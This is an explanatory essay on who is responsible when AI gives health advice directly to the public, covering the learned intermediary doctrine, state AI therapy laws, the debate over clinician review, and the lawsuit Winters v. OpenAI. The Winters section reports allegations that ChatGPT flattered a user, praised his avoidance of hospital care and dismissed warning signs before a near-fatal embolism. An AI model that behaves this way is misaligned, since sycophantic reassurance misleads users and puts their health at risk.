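# Oversight of AI advice that reaches the public without a professional in between

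## The learned intermediary rule and what it assumes

In health, direct-to-consumer AI means an AI system that advises the public without a professional reviewing the advice first. The most familiar examples are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people ask about symptoms, test results and medicines. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which roughly one in three US adults had consulted a chatbot for health information over the past year.

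American judges and regulators built much of medical safety law on the assumption that a trained person stands between the product and the patient. The learned intermediary doctrine is the clearest example. Under this rule, a maker of prescription products meets its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, and does not have to warn the patient. Judges gave reasons for the rule, and made exceptions to it, long before anyone could ask a chatbot a medical question. Together, those reasons and exceptions are a fair guide to what the professional was there to do.

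### One question about two drugs

For example, a patient taking verapamil for high blood pressure catches COVID-19 and gets the antiviral Paxlovid. He asks a chatbot whether the two drugs are safe together. It answers that they don't interact, and he takes both.

For a study presented in December 2023, Sara Grossman of Long Island University and her colleagues asked ChatGPT whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil. It replied that there were no reported interactions, according to *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. The researchers asked the question themselves, and nobody took the drugs. In fact ritonavir, one of the components of Paxlovid, slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low.

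Grossman's team had taken 39 questions from the files of a drug information service. The free version of ChatGPT gave no answer, or an incomplete or wrong one, to nearly three-quarters of them, according to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Shows Poor Performance in Answering Drug-Related Questions* (2023). ChatGPT-3.5 did much better on an easier test in *Accuracy of a chatbot in answering questions that patients should ask*, by Cornelison, Erstad and Edwards (2024). They asked it common patient questions about the 20 most prescribed medicines, and 97% of the replies were completely or mostly accurate. The gap probably reflects the questions, since people tend to send a drug information service the ones they could not answer themselves. OpenAI has long since replaced the models in both tests, so neither result gives an error rate for today's chatbots. The Paxlovid question is still useful because it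 is easy to say what a professional would have done with it.

A prescriber with the patient's medication list open would have seen the verapamil before writing the prescription. The prescriber could then, for example, have lowered the verapamil dose for a few days and monitored his blood pressure, or chosen a different treatment. If the prescriber had missed it, the pharmacy's software would normally have flagged the interaction, and the pharmacist could have phoned the surgery. One of them would have told the patient what dizziness or fainting might mean and whom to call. If he had still collapsed, someone would have known what he had taken, and there would have been someone he could sue.

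That is a good deal of work for one short consultation, and it divides into seven jobs:

1. Fitting general facts to one patient, including the drugs already in his cupboard.
2. Explaining warnings in words he can act on.
3. Catching errors, his own and other people's.
4. Sending the person on to a specialist or an emergency department when advice is not enough.
5. Following up, to learn whether the treatment worked or did damage.
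6. Reporting harm to the maker or the regulator, so that the next patient benefits.
7. Answering for mistakes, before a licensing board or a court.

Professionals do not always do these tasks well. In *Jensen v. Walgreen Co.*, a Utah Supreme Court decision, Justice Petersen (2025) described a case similar to the Paxlovid one, stating the facts in the light most favourable to the family, as the court must at that stage. Steven Jensen had taken the opioid oxycodone for years when his doctor added clonazepam, a sedative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires its strongest warning for that combination. Jensen and his wife asked the doctor about side effects, and he assured them it would be fine. The pharmacist overrode an on-screen warning and did not call the doctor. Jensen died within 36 hours. The doctor later testified that, had the pharmacist called, he would have said to fill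 the prescription as written. Neither the two professionals nor the software alert prevented the error, but the family still had someone to hold to account, and the court let their claim go forward.

### Who owes what to whom

Product liability is the law on what makers and sellers owe to people whom their products injure. Ordinarily, a maker must warn the people it can expect to use its product. A missing warning can itself count as a defect, even in a product made exactly as intended. A design defect, by contrast, is a flaw in the plan of the product that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Where strict liability applies, the injured person must show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the damage.

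Prescription drugs are an exception to the ordinary rule because the maker warns the doctor, chiefly through the labelling, instead of the patient. The doctor weighs the drug's risks against the patient's needs and tells the patient what matters. If the warning to the doctor was adequate, a patient who heard nothing has no failure-to-warn claim against the maker. The patient may have a claim against the doctor under the law of informed consent or malpractice, where the test is the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same circumstances. If the maker told the doctor too little, the patient can sue the maker. The patient must still be warned, and the doctrine determines who has that duty. Etkin and Joralemon insist on separating the doctrine, which governs what manufacturers owe, from malpractice law, which governs what doctors owe, because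 discussions of AI liability often blur the two.

Courts adopted the rule gradually. A New York court applied it in 1948 to the maker of a prescription suppository, partly because the company had made no claims to the patient's family. The phrase "learned intermediary" seems to date from 1966. Later judges most often quote the statement of the rule in a 1974 federal appeals court decision, in a case the drug maker lost.

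In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. No doctor was present. The vaccine contained live, weakened virus, and the package insert from its maker, Wyeth Laboratories, warned of the danger. The nurse had read the insert, but the clinic's nurses did not usually pass warnings on. Anita's mother, whose first language was Spanish, signed a form that released the state from liability and contained no warning. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. A jury found that the vaccine had caused her polio and awarded $200,000.

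Wyeth argued on appeal that it had warned the Texas health department and owed the family nothing more. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Judge Wisdom accepted the general rule because prescription drugs are complex and vary in their effects, and the doctor's choice is "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". But nobody at the clinic made that judgment, and Wyeth had every reason to know this. One of its own expert witnesses testified that the industry knew most people got this vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. The company therefore had to warn the parents or make sure someone else did.

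Wisdom's opinion makes two further points that matter for products that reach people directly. The signed form did not protect Wyeth, because a person cannot accept a risk she has never heard of. When a maker gives no warning, the court presumes that the user would have read and heeded one, unless the maker produces evidence otherwise. Wisdom held that the vaccine was legally "defective" without a warning, even though its benefits plainly outweighed its tiny risk.

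Other courts have given further reasons for the rule. Chief Justice Davis (2007), in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl*, listed the main ones before rejecting them: drug makers would find it hard to reach patients, patients rely on their doctors, doctors choose the drug, doctors are best placed to explain it, and a separate message from the company would disturb the doctor-patient relationship. Reed Smith, a law firm whose lawyers defend drug makers, has collected judicial statements in the rule's favour. In one, from 2022, Washington's highest court reasoned that manufacturers cannot write individual warnings because they do not know consumers' medical information. Kentucky's highest court worried in 2004 that a lay reader faced with scores of possible side effects might refuse needed treatment.

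These reasons cover surprisingly few of the seven jobs. They concern fitting the facts to the patient and explaining the warnings, but not following up or reporting harm. Judges probably had no cause to think about those two jobs because a patient with a prescription had a doctor to go back to.

The American Law Institute, a body that summarises US law in volumes called Restatements, included the rule in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in the late 1990s. Courts may adopt a Restatement or ignore it. Under section 6(d), a maker must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm", and to the patient when the maker "knows or has reason to know" that providers will not be in that position. This wording makes the rule depend on what the professional can actually do, so a doctor's name on a form would not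 obviously be enough.

Nearly every US state accepts the doctrine in some form, though the totals vary with the method of counting. In 2007, Davis counted only statutes and decisions of the highest state courts, and found 22 states. Others had counted as many as 48 by including lower-court decisions and federal judges' predictions of state law. Reed Smith now counts 37 states where the highest court or the legislature has accepted the doctrine, and finds at least some supporting precedent in every state. The defence lawyer who blogs as Bexis has published the cases state by state and lists no state that currently rejects the rule. Europe has no exact equivalent. Xu (2026) explains in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that civil-law countries there generally combine professional negligence with the EU's product liability regime.

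### When the professional is absent or passive

Mass vaccination is the least disputed exception to the rule. LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* summarises the leading case, a 1968 decision that, like *Reyes*, concerned Wyeth's polio vaccine. Both cases rest on the principle that when no one weighs the risk for each patient, the maker must warn the patient or arrange for someone else to do so.

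Oral contraceptives are a harder case, because a doctor does prescribe them. Carole MacDonald got her first prescription from her gynaecologist in 1973, at 26, and renewed it at annual visits. The dispenser and a booklet warned of abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal, and the booklet mentioned the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". In 1976 she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. The jury found that the maker, Ortho, had warned the gynaecologist adequately but had not adequately warned MacDonald, so Ortho's liability depended on whether it owed her a warning at all.

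Justice Abrams (1985), writing for Massachusetts's highest court in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.*, held that the maker of a birth control pill must warn users directly. She reasoned that a healthy woman choosing a contraceptive makes much of the decision herself, while her doctor's part is "relatively passive". The woman sees that doctor once a year and cannot remember everything in between, and Ortho could easily reach her in writing, as the FDA already required it to. Abrams also held that a jury could find a warning inadequate even if it followed the FDA's labelling rules. The dissenting judge replied that a prescription always involves a professional judgment, and that all but one of the courts to consider the pill had kept the ordinary rule.

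New Jersey went further in 1999, in a case about Norplant, a set of six hormone capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of a woman's upper arm. The women who sued alleged that Wyeth had advertised it heavily on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan* without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.*, Justice O'Hern (1999) reconsidered the old reasons for the rule. A company that advertises to patients can evidently reach them, and if it urges them to ask for a product by name, it cannot reasonably object that warning them would intrude on the doctor's role. Only the complexity of the subject might still justify the rule. O'Hern held that a manufacturer that advertises to consumers owes them a proper warning, though a warning that the FDA has approved counts as adequate unless the claimant shows otherwise.

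Few judges followed *Perez*. The same year, a federal appeals court applied the ordinary rule to Norplant under Texas law. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*, a critical account, notes that no other jurisdiction followed *Perez* until 2007, when West Virginia's highest court used its reasoning to reject the doctrine altogether. That case, usually known as *Karl*, arose after Nancy Gellner died suddenly on her third day of taking Propulsid, a drug her family doctor had prescribed. Her estate sued the doctor and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer invoked the doctrine. Davis saw no benefit in a rule that needed so many exceptions. Davis also reasoned that drug companies profit from their products and know the risks, and that if they can warn patients directly in the exceptional cases, they can do so in the rest. Justice Maynard (2007),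 in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, agreed and objected that under the doctrine the small-town doctor would stay in the lawsuit while the drug company dropped out. A dissent at the West Virginia Supreme Court (2007) defended the doctrine, with the Restatement's exceptions, as a well-recognised and reasoned approach.

Nine years later the West Virginia Legislature overrode the decision with *SB 15* (2016). The section it added to the state code, *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, requires a claimant to prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn providers who were in a position to reduce the risk. The section omits the Restatement's second limb, on warning patients, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, interprets it as the Restatement rule without any exceptions. Judges may still have a little room to develop exceptions, because the section's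 stated purpose is to "adopt and allow the development of" the doctrine.

When no one exercised professional judgment and the maker knew it, the courts that faced the question directly required the maker to warn the user. When a doctor took part but the choice came mainly from the patient or an advertisement, most courts kept the rule. A chatbot answering a patient at home looks much more like the clinic in Mission than like the Norplant campaign, so the case law gives firmer support for requiring its maker to warn the user.

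### AI behind the clinician and AI in front of the patient

Etkin and Joralemon draw the same distinction for AI prescribing advice. In one pathway, AI software inside the health record flags an interaction or suggests a dose, and the doctor decides. Lawyers and regulators call this clinical decision support. The doctrine may still protect the developer here, because there is a professional to receive its warnings. But Xu argues that when the AI gives a fluent answer with invented evidence, a busy doctor is less able than the developer to spot the fault, so the rule's assumption that the professional can judge the output fails even when a doctor is involved.

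In the other pathway, the AI advises the patient directly. The developer loses the rule's protection because there is no doctor for it to warn. Several of the older arguments for the rule also fail. The company can easily reach the patient because it is already talking to him, and it can't claim, as drug makers do, to know nothing about him when he has just typed in his age and prescriptions. *Jensen* offers a possible analogy. Petersen held there that the doctrine excuses a pharmacist from explaining a drug's general risks, but not from acting with reasonable care on a known risk to a particular customer. The analogy is limited, though, because pharmacists already owe their customers a duty of care, and whether a software company owes one is disputed.

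If a doctor prescribed the Paxlovid, its manufacturer can still rely on the warnings it gave that doctor, whatever a chatbot said afterwards, but the chatbot's developer has no intermediary. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI replacing the doctor might itself count as a learned intermediary. That would help the drug company but leave the patient looking for someone to hold responsible for the AI's advice.

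A developer that loses this defence may still win the case. When the doctrine "simply drops out of the calculus", a phrase O'Hern quotes from another court, general tort law applies, and it has few settled answers for chatbots. Strict liability requires a product, and many US states have no clear position on whether software is one, although at least one federal court has let a design defect claim against a chatbot company proceed. The EU has removed that doubt, as Xu notes, by including software in its revised Product Liability Directive. Negligence requires a duty and a standard of care, and nobody has settled whether to compare the chatbot with a careful pharmacist, a careful software company or a medical website. Etkin and Joralemon conclude only that the developer's exposure is real and growing.

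The Paxlovid answer also fits awkwardly into the law of warnings. In *Reyes*, the maker knew of a specific danger that the family did not hear about. The chatbot made a false statement that its developer may not have foreseen. The patient would have learned nothing about verapamil from a general notice that answers can be wrong and that users should see a doctor. O'Hern cited research on drug advertisements in which consumers often took advice to see a doctor as reassurance that their condition was treatable. But a developer cannot list in advance every wrong answer its system might give, so a court that required specific warnings would in practice be requiring correct answers.

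Even a clear liability rule would mainly cover the last of the seven jobs, answering for mistakes. It might also improve error-catching if the prospect of lawsuits made developers test more. Someone would still have to do the rest, and there are five main views about who. One is that a clinician must stay responsible for medical advice, whatever software helps produce it. Another is that the developer should be liable when its system's advice injures someone. A third is that consumer health AI should be treated as a medical device, which a regulator must clear before the public can use it. A fourth, staged authorisation, would let the AI itself practise within narrow limits, under supervision that loosens as its record improves. The last is that AI answers are information, like a book or a website, and that the user decides what to do with them.

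## The view that a clinician must stay responsible

Doctors' organisations are the main defenders of this view. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest in the US, prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence" because it wants software to assist doctors' judgement and never replace it. The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose members practise internal medicine, also prefers the term. In a policy paper, ACP (2024) recommended that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". It also wanted doctors to keep the ability to decide unaided, in case the software becomes unavailable.

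ACP's ethics committee gave fuller reasons in August 2026. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the committee argued that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate what a particular patient values over time, or form a therapeutic bond. It also warned that doctors who rely on AI, especially trainees, may lose diagnostic skill.

Accountability is probably the hardest of these to replace. A doctor who approves a dangerous prescription can lose her licence, and a court can compare what she did with the standard of care. A software company can pay damages, but a medical board can't strike off its chatbot. Keeping one person in charge also connects the seven jobs, because the doctor who weighs verapamil against Paxlovid also hears a week later that the patient fainted. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, predicts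 that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class" and that doctors aided by AI will give the best care.

### What the associations ask for

The Texas Medical Association opposed AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool and asked its delegates to raise the issue at the AMA's annual meeting in June 2026, as Pierce recounts in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A committee at the meeting recommended lobbying for a legal ban, but the delegates chose a milder text, which appears in the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026). They voted to seek laws requiring any autonomous or semi-autonomous tool to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and to have auditable data on its safety. This policy allows a good deal of automation as long as a doctor directs it. But it depends on there being a treating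 physician, and someone typing a question into a chatbot at home may not have one.

In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a professional body for digital health, published a framework on the doctor's role, following a May workshop to identify doctors' "non-delegable responsibilities" (Digital Medicine Society, 2026). In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA accepts that individual tasks will change and says it does not want to preserve them all. It expects doctors to remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement, the evolution of practice, the use of technology and the training of their successors. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, doubted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The framework is a statement of principle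 and cites no evidence that patients do better when a doctor keeps these responsibilities.

The AMA's later statements are a little harder to reconcile. In October it published a framework for AI agents. The framework's central idea, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, is that such systems must earn their authority, which seems to leave open the possibility that one of them will. In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

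The AMA also has its members' interests to protect. At the June meeting, its delegates kept a policy opposing independent practice by advanced practice nurses in the veterans' health system, also on the ground that doctors should lead the team. The AMA may still be right, but its position isn't evidence that a doctor's involvement improves results.

### Telehealth law already requires a licensed person

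State legislators faced a similar question when doctors began to treat patients by telephone and video. They generally decided that care takes place where the patient is. A doctor in Ohio who treats a patient in Texas by video normally needs permission to practise in Texas. Some states register out-of-state doctors, and a compact among most states speeds up licensing. The doctor must meet the same standard of care as in person. If a rash needs a closer look than the camera allows, the doctor has to arrange one.

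Prescribing rules go further, largely because of early internet pharmacies. Ryan Haight, a Californian teenager, died in 2001 after taking hydrocodone, an opioid, that he had bought online with a prescription from a doctor who had never seen him. Congress responded in 2008 with an act named after him, which generally requires at least one in-person examination before anyone prescribes a controlled drug over the internet. Federal regulators relaxed that requirement in 2020, during the pandemic, and have repeatedly extended the change. For other drugs, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, has long advised that prescribing based only on an online questionnaire falls below an acceptable standard. California law is more permissive, and since 2019 has accepted a questionnaire as the examination required before prescribing, provided that the licensed prescriber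 still meets the standard of care.

Under all these rules, software may take the patient's history and conduct the conversation, but a licensed person must make the decision. The rules therefore allow an AI to interview a patient and draft a prescription for a doctor to approve. An AI that issues the prescription itself needs a special exemption, such as the one behind Utah's pilots, to which the state's Medical Licensing Board has objected. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would go further and let AI qualify as a prescriber.

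### Illinois, Nevada and California

Three states have written the same idea into laws aimed at AI. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administration and record-keeping, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. They must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

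Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, applies more directly to the makers. A company may not claim that its AI can provide professional mental or behavioural health care. It also may not offer a system specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The penalty is up to $15,000 for each violation. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but not to treat patients directly.

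California's AB 489 took effect in January 2026 and covers every health profession, but it forbids less. In advertising or in the product itself, developers and deployers may not use words, letters or phrases that imply the AI holds a health-care licence or that a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation. Existing professional boards enforce the law and can seek court orders, but it sets no fine of its own.

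These laws would cover a chatbot called "Dr Anna, licensed therapist", but probably not the one that answered the Paxlovid question, because it claimed no licence and offered no therapy. General chatbots give a great deal of health advice in that way, so a state that wanted a clinician to be responsible for all of it would need a much broader prohibition. Texas has also applied the principle to health insurers, which under a 2025 law described by Pierce may not use AI to decide, even in part, that a patient's care is medically unnecessary.

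### The argument that review makes results worse

All these rules assume that a human check improves the result. In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA*, the AMA's own journal. They argue that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five thinking tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or can correct each decision, would then add more errors than she removed. They expect such AI to be ready for some, perhaps much, medical work by 2030.

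Much of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes from tests, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 hard cases, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 for those under standard care.

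A team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to ordinary practice in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. They gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 and two doctors the written emergency records of 76 patients at three stages of care, as Smithsonian Magazine describes. At triage, when staff decide how urgently a person needs care and where, the model named the exact or a very close diagnosis in about 67% of cases. The doctors scored about 55% and 50%, and the gap shrank as more information was added to the records, according to Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026). With 76 patients, the model's lead over the better doctor was about nine people. Much better models were available by the time the study appeared, so current systems may well do better.

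That emergency test compared AI with doctors working alone and did not measure how doctors would have done with the model's help. On that question, Emanuel and colleagues rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved results when humans alone had outperformed the AI, but worsened them when the AI alone had done better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest in highly trained experts, to distrust and override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They also point to chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers by 2017.

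A competent reviewer could add more errors than she removes if the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 AI decisions, correcting half of the AI's errors but wrongly overruling 1% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong 100 times, she removes 50 errors and adds 9, which leaves 59. If the AI is wrong only once, she removes half an error on average and adds about ten. With these invented rates, review increases the number of errors when the AI is wrong in fewer than about 2% of cases. In an interview in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel: 'We're going to have autonomous clinical AI'* (2026), Emanuel makes the same point with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

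The calculation treats all errors as equal, though. A reviewer who adds ten harmless changes and stops one fatal prescription has done good work. The kind of mistake she tends to make also matters. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) stresses automation bias, which leads a reviewer to accept too many of a machine's wrong recommendations. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to overrule too many right ones. Training might reduce either. Many participants in the experiments where AI alone beat doctors using it had never worked with advanced generative AI, according to a *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026).

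Two of the *JAMA* authors stand to gain if they are right. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His son Neal runs Curai and says he founded it to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds their thesis plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would like every essay to be printed beside a rebuttal from someone without a conflict of interest.

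### Better answers and healthier patients

The most useful rebuttal so far came from Sumant Ranji, a physician who draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Doctors learned from those attempts that improving on a measure such as guideline adherence does not always help patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he objects that many AI studies score separate steps, such as taking a history or naming a diagnosis, often with simulated patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI tool improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

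Emanuel could count the Kenyan trial as another disappointing partnership between clinicians and AI, since the clinicians there were using the AI. But the trial also weakens the inference from better paperwork or diagnoses to healthier patients, which most of the *JAMA* evidence relies on. This is less of a problem for the insulin trial, which measured progress towards the right dose in real patients, although adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than general practice.

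An unnamed reader commenting under Prasad's post adds that in nearly all of these studies, a human expert had assembled and checked the case before the model received it. The emergency records in Boston were messier, but trained staff had still examined the patients and written down what mattered, which a person asking a chatbot at home has to do alone.

Some evidence for keeping a clinician responsible is weaker than it looks. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models' urgency ratings with those that doctors at a Greek university hospital had given 39,375 patients. The two best models agreed with the doctors only 61.7% of the time. But the researchers treated the doctors' ratings as the correct answers, so no model could score better than the doctors, and some disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes.

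Emanuel concedes that researchers have done only a few of the studies in real clinical situations, and he blames this shortage on the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. The Boston researchers don't recommend letting AI diagnose alone. One of them, Peter Brodeur, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease but also order needless tests that could harm the patient. The claim that review makes care worse is therefore plausible for narrow tasks at which AI is already very accurate, but unproven for medicine in general.

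### Signing for what the AI did

If the law requires a clinician's approval, someone has to give it and take the blame if it is wrong. LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US prescribers about AI that issues prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. Three-quarters were physicians, most of the others were nurse practitioners, and 86% already used AI at work. Most came from one university hospital system, and the researchers expect that people with negative opinions were more likely to answer.

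Few of them wanted such a system. At most 5% supported it for new prescriptions, even of low-risk drugs, or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was higher for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. One respondent pointed out that signing refill requests is how a practice notices that a patient is overdue for a visit.

The respondents were more open to escalation, in which the AI passes a case to a human professional. The researchers described a system that stops and refers the case whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. Its confidence would have to be calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. About 67% of respondents would not permit AI prescribing without such a mechanism, and only 5.3% would let AI companies choose the threshold. In principle, this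 answers much of Emanuel's objection, because the clinician would mainly see cases where the AI is likely to be wrong and review is worthwhile. However, the researchers note that language models tend to be overconfident, and an overconfident system refers too few cases.

They also asked what the clinician should see when a case arrives. If the medical evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted a comparison of the options. If the AI had data on too few similar patients, 46.9% wanted it to show only the clinical data, without a recommendation, while 36.9% still preferred the comparison. Withholding a recommendation in that case would at least keep a busy reviewer from deferring to one based on too little data.

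To study blame, the researchers wrote four versions of a case in which a patient has a serious reaction to a drug the AI prescribed. In two versions, the AI had acted without telling anyone how confident it was. In the other two, it had referred the case to a clinician, who had agreed and recorded why. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they held the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient in all four versions, but the gap was smallest when an unsure AI had referred the case. They held the patient least responsible, although the patient had consented to the use of the AI.

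LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians will accept more responsibility when they can see the AI's uncertainty and make a real decision. The evidence for this is thin. It comes partly from a 0.16-point difference between two versions that both showed the clinician the AI's confidence, and nobody asked respondents how they would feel if they had to decide in a hurry. The evidence that respondents fear blame is clearer. One wrote that if the clinician is responsible at all, "then I would never want to use AI".

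That fear is reasonable, because a clinician with a queue of 200 AI-written prescriptions and a minute for each has a prescriber's legal duty but not enough time to fulfill it. In *Jensen*, two professionals let a dangerous drug combination through. When a clinician signs, the family knows whom to sue, but the signature protects the patient only if that clinician can find the error and has the authority to stop the drug.

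### A trial, and what it would leave unsolved

A randomised trial could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would assign patients describing their own problems in their own words to one of three arrangements: the AI's decision takes effect without review, a clinician reviews every decision, or a clinician reviews only the cases that the AI refers. A fourth group, treated by clinicians without AI, would provide a baseline. The reviewers would need to work at the speed of an ordinary clinic. The researchers would then compare treatment failures, emergency admissions and deaths over the following months, and check how often the reviewers' corrections were right.

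Such a trial would have to be large, because serious harm is rare. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 4,700 people in each group to detect a fall in serious harm from 1% of patients to 0.5%, and about 47,000 to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would also need legal permission for the unreviewed group, and it would make sense to start with low-risk decisions. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, for a drug that prevents a complication of transplants. Doctors could veto the algorithm in that trial, so it cannot show what happens without them.

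Even if the evidence clearly favoured review, checking every answer would take a great many clinicians. If a third of US adults consult a chatbot about health, as in the poll cited earlier, that is nearly 90 million people. If each asked one question a week and a clinician spent three minutes on the answer, review would occupy roughly 130,000 clinicians full time, in a country with about a million practising doctors. Many of these users pay nothing for the chatbot, and it is hard to see who would pay the reviewers. Some users turned to it because they could not get an appointment, and review would leave them waiting for a doctor again. Reviewing only the cases the AI refers would cost far less, but if the AI confidently gave a wrong answer, it would not refer the case and no clinician would see it.

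## The view that the developer should answer in court

If no clinician reads a chatbot's answer before the patient does, the developer is the only party besides the patient with much control over it. On this view, the company that designs the system and profits from it should owe a duty directly to its users, and should pay when bad advice injures them.

The argument for this view predates software. In 1944 California's highest court ruled for Gladys Escola, a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a broader rule, under which a maker would pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody could prove carelessness. He argued that a maker can foresee dangers that its customers can't, and that it can insure against the cost of injuries and spread that cost across everyone who buys the product. The court adopted his rule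 in 1963, and most other states followed.

Traynor's argument applies well to a chatbot, because a developer that corrects the answer about verapamil corrects it for everyone who asks, while a careful doctor protects only her own patients. OpenAI can improve its answers. In May 2026 it claimed a 71% reduction in factual problems in a new model's health answers, drawing on more than 260 doctors who had reviewed over 700,000 responses, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. The company also holds test results and internal messages that an injured person can usually obtain only by suing.

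### Winters v. OpenAI, step by step

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations, which he would have to prove. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

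Winters began using ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model, in June 2024. He had been ill for two years and felt that doctors had dismissed him. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the answer included advice to consult a health-care provider. He alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal. By March 2025, ChatGPT was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements.

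In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend" and suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before he collapsed on 13 July, he asked about a tender spot in his groin, and it answered that this was "not something dangerous". He had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking arteries in the lungs) and nearly died.

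To win in negligence, Winters must first show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care. California law presumes that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others, but judges make exceptions for policy reasons. In a Florida case about a mass shooting that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged, OpenAI has denied any duty to warn and argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Winters is in a better position than the Florida claimant because he was the user and the advice was addressed to him.

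His strict liability claims require a defect but not carelessness. California courts have two tests for a defective design, and a product that fails either one is defective.

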